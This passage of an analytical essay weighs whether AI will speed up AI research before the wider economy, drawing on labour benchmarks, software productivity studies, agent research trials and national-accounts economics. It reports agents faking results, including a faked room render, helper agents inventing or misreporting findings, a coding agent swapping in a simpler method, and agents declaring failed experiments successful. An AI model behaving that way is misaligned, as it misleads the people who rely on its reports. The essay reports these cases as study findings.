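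Most of the calculation about past growth could therefore be correct without showing which change comes first. The third step does address the order, but its best example comes from a laboratory science. The second step may matter more to the economy-first view, because if the number of experiments labs can run soon limits automated AI research, labs could automate research early and still have to wait for the wider economy to supply more chips.

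Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over more tasks gradually, mainly because companies keep adding computing power. They predict several waves of job losses, obvious to most people, before AI causes explosive growth or large medical advances, and they think public opinion will have shifted profoundly by then.

### Epoch's position in 2026

Epoch AI has not adopted this picture as its own forecast. The essay appeared in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, where posts present their authors' views, which Epoch AI does not necessarily endorse. Epoch AI's recent publications do not settle the order of events. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye asked in the newsletter whether AI can automate AI R&D yet, and Epoch AI summarised their answer as "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A week earlier, Jason Li and Bye had written that the computing power now under construction could support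 more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be enough work for those agents.

Phil Trammell's July 2026 report, listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, is closer to Erdil and Barnett's second step. Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up a problem, coordinating the work and combining the results might hold back even millions of virtual researchers. This is another reason automated research might accelerate less than the size of its workforce suggests. But his argument assumes that AI has already automated R&D, so it doesn't support the claim that ordinary jobs will be automated first.

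## The case that the same limits hold AI back in both places

On the common-limits view, current AI systems are a long way from automating R&D for the same reasons they have done so little for most businesses. They make unpredictable mistakes, learn very little from doing a job, lose track of instructions during long projects, and judge their own work poorly. An accountant with those weaknesses would need constant supervision. A researcher would arguably need even more, because research projects can last months, most ideas fail, and each failure should change what the researcher tries next.

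If the same limits hold AI back in the labs and in the wider economy, AI cannot speed up AI research much without also raising ordinary productivity. Weak economic results would then be better evidence about progress in the labs than the labs-first view implies.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the best-known version of this argument in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for the podcast, for jobs such as cleaning up transcripts and choosing clips. The models did many of these jobs passably, but they didn't improve with his feedback over time, as a human editor would. He could rewrite the instructions, but he compared that to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and then giving written notes to the next. Patel guessed that by about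 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do.

In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025) he extended the argument to automated research. Labs were spending heavily to train models in specific office skills, which he took as a sign that the models could not learn such skills on the job. He found it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how to give AI that ability.

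That last step is weaker than it sounds, because a system can help build an ability it lacks. An AI that retains nothing from one day to the next could still test thousands of training methods, and one of them might produce a system that remembers. Patel's argument is stronger as a claim about pace. If good research depends on months of accumulated experience, people will still have to do the most valuable part of the work as long as AI systems can't accumulate that experience.

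### Missing ability or slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect gradual change, but for partly different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they treat improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate processes. Adoption can take decades, as it did with electricity. Factories gained most from electric motors only after their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that progress rises in proportion to research activity, since the number of AI papers had been growing very fast without a clear matching increase in progress.

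Patel rejects slow adoption as the main explanation. He argues that an AI that could work like a person would be easier to hire than a new employee, because it could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and there would be less risk of a bad hire.

This disagreement matters a great deal for the labs. If weak results come mainly from missing abilities, the same abilities will be missing when a lab uses the model. If they come mainly from slow adoption, they reveal little about a lab, which avoids most of those delays. The table sorts common problems on this basis:

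| Problem in ordinary work | Cause | Would an AI lab have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI makes occasional mistakes, so someone has to check everything | Missing ability | Yes, though automatic tests can catch some mistakes |
| It repeats errors that its user has already corrected | Missing ability | Yes, though a lab can retrain the model on its own work |
| It forgets instructions and earlier decisions in a long project | Missing ability | Yes |
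| It cannot tell an important result from a trivial one | Missing ability | Yes, especially in choosing what to study |
| The law requires a qualified person to sign | Obstacle to adoption | Rarely |
| Another organisation controls the necessary data | Obstacle to adoption | Rarely, for data about the lab's own research |
| Old software has no convenient way for an AI to use it | Obstacle to adoption | Less often, since labs write many of their own tools |
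| Teams and approvals assume that people do the work | Obstacle to adoption | Partly, but management can change them |

Some problems belong in both groups. Old software is an obstacle partly because AI can't use a computer as well as a clerk can. If it could, it could operate the software through the screen. Human review is also hard to classify. A firm may require it because AI work is unreliable or because nobody has changed the rules.

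### Paid work with the obstacles removed

One way to separate the causes is to remove the obstacles and see how much AI can do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Remote Labor Index* with real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations, data analysis and web applications. The 240 projects took professionals over 6,000 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, or about 25 hours each on average. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with a paid professional's, and the index gives the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

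The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, while its Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the newer agents also had better supporting software and a second AI to criticise their drafts.

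Law, data access and corporate caution can explain very few of these failures, so the index is good evidence that AI lacks abilities that ordinary work requires. It is less clear whether research requires the same abilities. Many of the projects involve operating graphical software, which current agents do poorly. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. AI researchers rarely need this kind of modeling, but they do need assistants that don't fake results.

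The Center for AI Safety also found that agents' success rate did not fall as projects took humans longer. Agents could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but could do in minutes some jobs that would take a person hours. This counts against the simplest form of the common-limits view, in which a single level of ability determines how well AI does at everything. A model could be poor at most freelance work but good at the tasks that speed up AI research.

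AI's difficulty in judging work seems more likely to carry over to AI research. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it to match human evaluators' overall pass rate on older models. The judge then approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. The judge failed partly because it could not use the professional software well enough to inspect the files, a limitation that would matter less in a lab that works mostly in code.

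The index leaves out much of what worries Patel. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an Epoch researcher tested a messier task by asking Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article from survey data. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the draft had improved in some ways but had new errors, and the researcher preferred to start again. The model's weaknesses included poor data analysis and too little knowledge of what the researcher wanted. This was one person's trial with a model from late 2025, but it shows how a capable assistant can fail to save time.

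### More code, fewer finished products

Software development is closer to AI research, and companies already use AI for it on a large scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are packages of code changes submitted for approval. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

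Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, so He and colleagues prefer an estimate that compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI and adjusts for company-wide changes in each month. By that estimate, output rose by a factor of 1.46. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so even this estimate may partly reflect who chose to use AI most. Conditions were also unusually favourable, since the company set no limits on AI use.

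Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The company let AI take over much of the checking. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes. This is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues warn that the measure misses many defects.

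Some human review therefore turned out to be removable, and a lab could remove it too. Developers disagree about whether to do so. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains and another that wants people accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM forbids human review in its instructions to AI agents.

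He and colleagues also found that adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones. The smaller figure could be due to chance. Older code may be hard for AI because it uses older technology, or because understanding it takes knowledge nobody wrote down. The data don't show which explanation is right, and only the second would worry a lab much.

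Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, was associated with 17.3 times as many lines of code and 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but only 50% more projects and 30% more releases of finished software.

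Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI-assisted output of one stage and the human effort of the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With that elasticity, and supposing that both inputs start at 1 and count equally, output at a single stage is:

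output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work arriving from the earlier stage and H is human effort. Doubling A raises output by about 21%. Even an unlimited supply of A raises it by only 26%, because the people at the next stage can handle no more.

This estimate is the best quantitative support for the common-limits view, because research also passes through stages, several of which people still control. But it describes software teams in which people did the later work. If AI learned to review code and manage releases, the constraint would move or disappear. The company in the study by He and colleagues had already begun to hand over code review to AI. A count of releases may also understate the gain, because some releases can contain more than others.

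More new apps appeared in the marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The new apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them. Slowness in finding apps would not hold back a lab's own research.

### Direct tests on AI research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when data in tables has shifted away from a model's expected input. The papers had not yet been published, so the agents could not look up the answers. One of each paper's authors graded the agent's attempt as a conference reviewer would.

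Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit and separate computing credit. The agents did all the engineering except for fixing one software bug, which the organisers patched. They rented and repaired computing systems, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The human reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

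The agents' initial ideas resembled those of the human authors, but they abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents asked AI reviewers for criticism and received much of the same criticism that human experts later gave, but they added caveats instead of redesigning the research. They also exceeded the page limit, ignored rules they had earlier acknowledged, and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

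The agents showed three of the four weaknesses. They had poor judgement, lost track of instructions and did not learn enough from failure. The fourth, unreliability, did less damage because the main agent caught all five cases in which its helpers had invented or misreported results.

Another run on the second question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, failed in similar ways. The agent found realistic data that the earlier one had largely neglected, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The whole study rests on five runs, including two pilots, and two research questions. The reviewers, who were also co-authors of the study, knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They released the reviews so that others could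 check their interpretation. They did not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and they did not test the later GPT-6.

An older case study, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), had more trouble with the engineering. Trehan and Chopra built a chain of six AI agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and used Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 to write and run the code. Three of their four machine-learning projects failed during the experiments or their evaluation. When a training program ran slowly, the coding agent treated the delay as an error and replaced the proposed method with a simpler one. In another case, the system continued even though its baseline, the existing method it needed for comparison, performed 95% below the published level.

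The fourth project led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. People still helped choose the idea, noticed faulty output that the system had missed and toned down the paper's claims. Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that four projects without controlled comparisons cannot show how common each failure is.

Together, the two studies suggest that AI agents' engineering has improved faster than their judgement. Trehan and Chopra's agents often declared success when an experiment had plainly failed, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents dropped their more marketable claims and reported negative results honestly. The tasks and supporting software differed too much to measure the improvement. Still, the later study's failures are harder to blame on broken code, and they occurred in the part of research that proponents of the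 common-limits view expect to be difficult.

### Where research has fast feedback

Those who expect AI to transform AI labs before the wider economy can reply that AI research offers fast, checkable feedback that much ordinary work lacks. This feedback can make up for some of the models' unreliability. Chan and colleagues note that models have recently improved at mathematics and coding by learning which of their own attempts succeed. Kirgis and colleagues themselves cite cases in which agents beat human experts at narrow tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model.

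How much this helps depends on how much of frontier research consists of improving a known measure, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most progress comes from thousands of small, measurable improvements, agents with poor judgement could still speed it up considerably, and it would matter little that they failed to write a good conference paper.

Other research tasks, such as choosing a question, have no quick test. The value of an unusual idea may become clear only after several failed versions. Judging whether the evidence is strong enough to abandon a line of work is also hard to check, and the agents in the NeurIPS test gave up too early. Some questions have measurable answers that are slow or expensive to get. A method that improves a small model may not improve a very large one, and finding out requires a long training run.

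AI reviewers might supply some of the missing feedback. If they could reliably recognise good research, labs could use their verdicts to train agents to have better judgement. In the NeurIPS test, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, which fits the human verdicts. But the agents produced no good papers, so the test could not show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised one.

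## What national productivity statistics can register

Ordinary productivity growth is evidence against rapid progress in AI research only if such progress would noticeably raise measured productivity. That depends largely on the size of the AI industry and on how statisticians value the research that companies do for themselves.

### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten published a rule for adding up productivity gains across an economy. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

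growth of national TFP ≈ sum over all industries of (Domar weight × growth of the industry's own TFP)

An industry's Domar weight is its sales divided by GDP. The rule applies to small changes in an efficient economy, where markets have already put labour, capital and materials to their best use. Reallocating them after a small improvement therefore adds almost nothing, and the economy's gain is what the improved industry saves, valued at market prices.

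The weights use total sales because a more productive industry gets more out of everything it buys, including materials from other industries. Suppose an economy's only final product is bread. Bakers buy $40 of flour from millers and sell $100 of bread. GDP is $100, since the price of the bread includes the flour. If the bakers learn to make 1% more bread from the same flour, labour and ovens, GDP rises by $1, which is 1% of their sales rather than 1% of the $60 they add to the flour. The bakers' weight is 1 and the millers' is 0.4, so the weights sum to 1.4. If both industries become 1% more productive, GDP rises by 1.4%.

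Now take an industry with sales of 0.5% of GDP that doubles its productivity. The effect on national TFP is:

0.005 × ln 2 ≈ 0.0035, or about 0.35%

The 0.35% gain happens only once, and the industry would have to double its productivity again to get the same gain the following year. A small industry can still make a difference to national productivity if it keeps improving very fast for many years, as computer manufacturing did in the 1980s and 1990s.

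### The weight of the AI industry

Official statistics have no category for AI. Spending on it falls under data processing, cloud computing, software publishing and other headings. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate the total for the United States from data centres' electricity use, the characteristics of the chips inside them and the hourly price of renting those chips. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in other roles.) Their estimates for 2025, set against an American GDP of roughly $30 trillion, give these results under Hulten's rule:

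| Activity | Value in 2025 | Share of GDP | Effect on national TFP if productivity doubles | Effect if productivity rises tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selling AI services | $164 billion | 0.55% | 0.38% | 1.3% |
| Research and training (computing only) | $110 billion | 0.37% | 0.25% | 0.8% |

Both values are rough estimates. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their computing power, so Korinek and McKelvey assume that half goes to research and training and half to running models. They also assume that revenue from AI services is 1.5 times the cost of the computing used to provide them. The estimates cover the whole American AI sector, not just the frontier labs, but the research figure leaves out researchers' pay.

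If AI services became twice as productive over a year, annualised growth in each quarter would be about 0.4 percentage points higher. Ordinary revisions to the national figures are larger. The recent revision to labour productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 was 0.7 points, and the revision to GDP growth in the third quarter was 0.9 points. Someone who already knew about the doubling could look for it in these figures, but nobody could discover it from them. A doubling confined to research would be even harder to find.

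A tenfold productivity gain in AI services within a year would add 1.3% to national TFP. That is more than all of American TFP growth in 2025, which was 0.8%, and it ought to stand out if statisticians measured it correctly. The industry's share of GDP is also rising quickly. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on AI computing grew by 142% in 2025. If it grew as fast in 2026, AI services would reach about 1.3% of GDP and computing for research about 0.8%. Doubling productivity would then add about 0.9% to national TFP if it happened in AI services, or 0.6% if it happened in research computing. The industry is therefore small enough to hide a moderate speed-up for now, but not a very large one, and not for many more years at this rate of growth.

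### Research valued at what it costs

Another obstacle, besides size, is that labs mostly use their research themselves instead of selling it. Since 2013, American national accounts have treated R&D spending as investment, like spending on factories and machines. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, would ideally value research by its eventual benefits. But nobody can observe those benefits in advance, and research that a company does for its own use has no sale price. BEA therefore adds up what the research cost, including projects that fail, just as it includes unsuccessful oil wells in investment.

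To turn spending into a quantity, statisticians divide it by a price index, called a deflator. Crawford, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System*, explain how BEA builds the one for R&D. It starts with the cost of what researchers use, mainly wages but also materials, services and worn-out equipment, and subtracts TFP growth in the private nonfarm business sector:

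growth of R&D prices = growth of research input costs − growth of TFP in the business sector

If input costs rise by 3% and TFP by 1%, the price of research rises by 2%. In effect, BEA assumes that researchers become more productive at the same rate as everyone else.

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on research in each of two years, and AI lets it do ten times as much research in the second. If BEA's price index rises by 2%, the lab's measured research falls by about 2%. An accurate index would have fallen by about 90%, and measured research would have risen tenfold. If every American lab made the same gain, national output should rise by about 0.8%, as in the table above, but the official figures would include almost none of that increase. If a lab instead used AI to do the same research at a tenth of the cost, the figures would show its research falling by about 90%.

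BEA's economists knew that their productivity adjustment was rough. In *Industry-level Output Price Indexes for R&D*, Robbins, Belay and colleagues (2012) describe the productivity of research as the hardest question they faced, because there was very little evidence and informed opinion varied widely. Their index rose by 1.2% a year between 1998 and 2007, compared with 2.7% for input costs alone. They also discuss a British estimate by Corrado, Goodridge and Haskel, who inferred the productivity of research from how measured productivity varied with industries' research intensity. By that method, British R&D prices fell by 7.5% a year between 1981 and 2005. The countries and periods differ, but a gap of almost nine percentage points a year is too large to ignore. If the British method is closer to the truth, official figures were already understating the growth of research long before AI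 could help with it.

Some of a lab's work may count as software instead of R&D. In 2014 BEA kept research on software under software investment to avoid counting it twice. The classification makes little difference here, because BEA also values software that firms write for themselves by what it cost to produce.

Quarterly figures are even weaker because the main surveys of R&D are annual. Crawford and colleagues explain that BEA fills in the quarters using the research expenses that publicly traded companies report. A privately owned lab could suddenly double its research budget without affecting that indicator.

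Better research should eventually affect GDP when an AI lab sells better models. But if the lab charges the same price for a much better model, the improvement raises measured output only if statisticians adjust for quality.

### Falling prices for the same capability

Korinek and McKelvey argue that much of AI's growth goes uncounted at this point. They make the case in their paper and in "Where is AI in GDP Statistics?", a policy brief for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank.

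One study tracked the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. The price per token (roughly a fragment of a word) fell by about 97% a year. Models' answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times longer each year, which offset part of the saving. After allowing for that, the price of a given capability fell by 94% a year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much as the year before. Statistical agencies regard falls of 20–30% a year as exceptional, even for fast-improving products such as semiconductors.

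When prices fall nearly as fast as output rises, revenue grows much more slowly than output. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the quality-adjusted output of the American AI sector, including research, grew by more than 2,000% in 2025, while spending grew by 142%. GDP includes AI spending that is part of final demand, but most AI services are inputs to other companies' products, and GDP counts inputs only as part of the value of final products. If all the improvement in quality had passed through to final products, it would have added about 2 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call these figures an upper bound, and do not claim that the measurement error is yet large enough to change the headline figures much.

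As a rough check, Hulten's rule implies that a sixteenfold improvement in AI services would add about 1.1% to national TFP, based on the average of their shares of GDP in 2024 and 2025. That is more than all the TFP growth in official figures for 2025. Part of the gain belongs to chip makers. Either the official figures missed most of the improvement, or the improvement was worth much less to users than a sixteenfold fall in price suggests.

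There are good reasons to suspect the second explanation. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, points out that extra speed and power may be very valuable up to a point and worth little beyond it. A person who uses AI to summarise emails does not benefit sixteen times as much when the summaries cost a sixteenth as much. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. But many people use chatbots without paying, and measures that rely on revenue leave out that use. So the statistics probably miss some real gain, but a measure built on benchmarks is likely to exaggerate it.

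### Large gains and complementary inputs

Hulten's rule is accurate for small changes in productivity, but not necessarily for a tenfold gain. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with American electricity production. Each has sales of about 4% of GDP, so the rule gives them equal importance. But a large fall in electricity production would do far more damage than a similar setback at Walmart, because other industries cannot easily replace electricity.

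The same dependence reduces the benefit of a large improvement. If electricity suddenly became very cheap, factories would still need workers, machines and materials, which would soon limit any increase in output. Economists call inputs that need each other complements. Allowing for such effects raises Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of the damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output. They also calculate that complementarity took 20 percentage points off cumulative US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014, because industries that improved slowly came to make up a larger share of the economy.

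One of their example economies shows how much this could matter for AI. Every industry in it uses only labour, and workers can move freely between industries. A number θ measures how easily buyers switch from one product to another. If an industry starts at 0.5% of GDP and its productivity rises to A times its old level, total output becomes the following multiple of what it was:

(0.995 + 0.005 × A^(θ−1))^(1/(θ−1))

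As θ approaches 1, this gives the same answer as Hulten's rule. The table compares that case with one in which the industry's product complements the others (θ = 0.5) and one in which it can replace them (θ = 2):

| Rise in the industry's productivity | Total output, complements | Total output, Hulten's rule | Total output, substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | +0.3% | +0.35% | +0.5% |
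| Tenfold | +0.7% | +1.2% | +4.5% |
| Hundredfold | +0.9% | +2.3% | +50% |

If the industry's productivity doubles, the three cases give results too close to tell apart in real data, but they differ greatly if it rises a hundredfold. If the product and other goods are complements, people spend a smaller share of their income on it as it gets cheaper, and even an unlimited productivity gain would add only about 1% to output. If they are substitutes, spending and workers move into the improving industry, which grows from 0.5% of the economy to about a third.

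Baqaee and Farhi report that most evidence suggests inputs are complements, at least between whole industries. If AI services are like other inputs, huge technical improvements could have only a small effect on the economy, and official figures showing a small effect would be accurate. Korinek and McKelvey think AI may be different. Better chips and free online services mostly helped people do things, so the gains depended on how much people could do with them, but sufficiently capable AI could do the work itself. Buyers would then compare the price of AI with human wages instead of with the price of last year's models. AI prices might stop falling so fast, and growth that had not shown up in GDP could appear there quite suddenly.

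This is possible, but the data don't show it. The possibility means that AI's small weight today is a poor guide to its weight in an economy where AI replaces many workers. Even today, frontier labs' sales may be an imperfect measure of their importance, because the theorem assumes that firms take prices as given, and these labs have some power over theirs.

The AI industry's Domar weight also leaves out productivity gains among its customers. If hospitals or insurers become more productive by reorganising their work around AI, each industry's gain counts separately, with a much larger Domar weight. A 1% gain across industries whose sales equal half of GDP would add 0.5% to national TFP, more than a doubling of productivity in AI services would add. Hulten's theorem therefore explains why a speed-up confined to the labs would be hard to see, but it gives no reason to expect that large gains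 spread across the economy would be missing from the statistics, although some services are hard to measure for other reasons.

### Software and recent American growth

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that gains from AI are already visible in American productivity statistics. Two of them, Corrado and Haskel, also worked on the British estimate of falling research prices.

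Bontadini and colleagues separate the production of knowledge, such as software and R&D, from the rest of the economy, which uses that knowledge to make goods and services. AI can make knowledge producers more productive and give everyone else more and better software. American labour productivity grew by 0.8% a year from 2012 to 2017 and by 2.0% a year from 2017 to 2024. They calculate that software and research on software contributed half of the growth in the later period and half of the 1.2-point acceleration.

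These contributions are large, but they come from all the software that firms use, including payroll systems and databases, and the calculation does not separate out the part that uses AI. Bontadini and colleagues note that language models improved faster and faster during the later period, thanks to the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. But few ordinary firms could have gained much from it so soon, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, when most of the period was over. Growth in the earlier period was also historically low, by their own account, so some acceleration would not have been surprising even without a new technology.

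Their figures also imply that software contributed about 0.4 percentage points of the 0.8% annual productivity growth before 2017, so it supplied roughly half of the growth in both periods. Its contribution rose a great deal, but only in proportion to everything else, which makes it hard to attribute the acceleration to a breakthrough in software. Luck's comparison of industries tested for an effect of AI more directly and found none through 2024. The evidence that AI already shows up in productivity statistics is therefore much weaker than the evidence that software matters for growth.

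The paper is more persuasive about how large AI's effect could become. Software production and delivery now make up about 4% of GDP in some economies, a share that British steam-engine production reached only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology first appeared. A general improvement in how people make software would therefore have a large weight in national productivity from the start. If AI doubled the productivity of all software production, Hulten's rule implies that national TFP would rise by about 2.8%, several times the effect of the same improvement in AI services alone. If AI raised productivity by only 30%, in line with the extra software releases that Demirer and colleagues found among developers using AI, the gain would be about 1%. That would be easy to miss if it were spread over several years.

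Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI could eventually add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. Their projections depend on how much better they assume AI is than an average technology. An extra percentage point would lift US productivity growth from its post-war average of about 2% a year to about 3%, and after several years the increase would be visible despite data revisions and ordinary fluctuations.

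## The computer industry's productivity boom during the Solow paradox

From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, productivity grew extraordinarily fast among American computer and chip makers but unusually slowly in the national economy. In a book review for the *New York Times*, the economist Robert Solow (1987) wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The book had said there was no need to show that new technology had changed the pace of productivity growth. Solow took this as a sign of embarrassment that growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan, despite what everyone felt was a technological revolution.

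American labour productivity grew 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 but only 1.1% a year afterwards, according to Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell from 1.9% to 0.2% a year. Later estimates of TFP growth in the slow period are a little higher, at 0.3–0.4% a year, but still show a slowdown. Solow's remark combines two puzzles: why growth slowed after 1973, and why computers did not speed it up again. Triplett quotes the economist Zvi Griliches, who called the slowdown a problem "but not a computer problem". The second puzzle is the relevant one for AI, and it is much easier to explain.

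### How fast computing improved

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated what it cost to perform a standard set of calculations with pencil and paper, mechanical calculators and successive generations of computers. Converted from his logarithmic rates and adjusted for inflation, the cost fell as follows:

| Period | Fall in the cost of computation, % a year |
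| --- | --- |
| 1945–55 | 36 |
| 1955–65 | 35 |
| 1965–75 | 30 |
| 1975–85 | 19 |
| 1985–95 | 52 |
| 1995–2006 | 46 |

According to Nordhaus's figures, computation became about 1,700 times cheaper in the decade after 1985, which includes the year of Solow's remark. Official price indexes for computers fell much more slowly, partly because a computer also contains parts such as disk drives, which did not get cheaper as fast as raw calculation. Nordhaus's figures therefore exaggerate how fast the computer industry's productivity grew, but other methods also give very high rates.

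### Fast growth with a small weight

Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated productivity growth in computer and chip making from prices. If chips keep getting cheaper relative to other goods while chip makers' costs for labour and equipment do not, the makers must be producing more from the same inputs. Otherwise they would go out of business. Their results for the American nonfarm business sector were:

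| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer makers' output, % of total | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Computer makers' TFP growth, % a year | 11.6 | 11.6 | 16.3 |
| Chip makers' output, % of total | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chip makers' TFP growth, % a year | 30.9 | 22.7 | 45.0 |
| TFP growth in other businesses, % a year | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| TFP growth in the whole sector, % a year | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.25 |

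(The growth rates are logarithmic, so 30.9 means a rise of about 36% a year.) By Hulten's rule, each industry's contribution is its weight multiplied by its productivity growth. In a typical year between 1974 and 1990, this gives:

computers: 0.010 × 11.6% ≈ 0.12%

chips: 0.003 × 30.9% ≈ 0.09%

together: about 0.2%

Chip makers' productivity was growing roughly 150 times as fast as that of other businesses, yet they added less than a tenth of a percentage point to national growth. Total factor productivity across the economy rose by only 0.4% a year, a figure that gave little sign of the boom. Computer and chip makers supplied about half of that growth, although their output was equal to little more than 1% of the total.

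Businesses that bought computers also had too few of them to transform the growth figures, even on generous assumptions. Nordhaus estimates that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. Triplett cites calculations in which computer equipment added about 0.2 percentage points a year to output growth, or 0.3 to 0.4 if computers earned much higher returns than other investments.

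Many economists thought instead that computers had raised output in ways the statistics missed. More than 70% of private computer investment went to trade, finance, property and other services, where output is hard to measure. Cash machines, for example, saved customers time, but banks usually did not charge for that convenience, so it did not count as output. Triplett accepts that such errors may have hidden some of the benefit, but he doubts that they explain the post-1973 slowdown, because it was abrupt and any increase in measurement error must have been gradual.

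Triplett also explains why an economy can feel more innovative than its productivity figures suggest. People notice how many new things appear, while productivity growth depends on how many appear relative to what already exists. The number of products in the average American grocery store roughly quadrupled from 2,200 in 1948 to 9,000 in 1972, then roughly doubled to 19,000 by 1994. Stores added more products in the second period, but the percentage growth was slower. Counts of new AI products and AI-written code can mislead in the same way.

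### What changed after 1995

Labour productivity growth rose from 1.6% a year in 1991–95 to 2.7% in 1996–99. Oliner and Sichel attribute about two-thirds of the increase to information technology. Businesses bought far more computers, software and communications equipment, which gave each worker more to work with and added almost half a percentage point to annual growth. Faster productivity growth in making computers and the chips inside them added about a quarter of a point.

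Chip making changed the most. Its annual contribution to TFP growth rose from 0.13 to 0.41 percentage points because its productivity growth doubled and the industry was larger. If its weight had stayed at 0.6%, faster productivity growth would have raised its contribution to only about 0.27 points.

Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, found a similar acceleration using a broader measure of output. TFP growth rose from 0.34% a year in 1973–95 to 0.99% in 1995–98, while computer prices, which had fallen 15% a year in the early 1990s, began falling 28% a year. They distinguish making computers more efficiently, which raises national TFP, from using more of them, which may raise only labour productivity.

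The internet contributed little to the revival at first. Oliner and Sichel took a high estimate of online sales in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online cut costs by 10%. That would have saved about $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output, and added well under 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

### How far the gains spread

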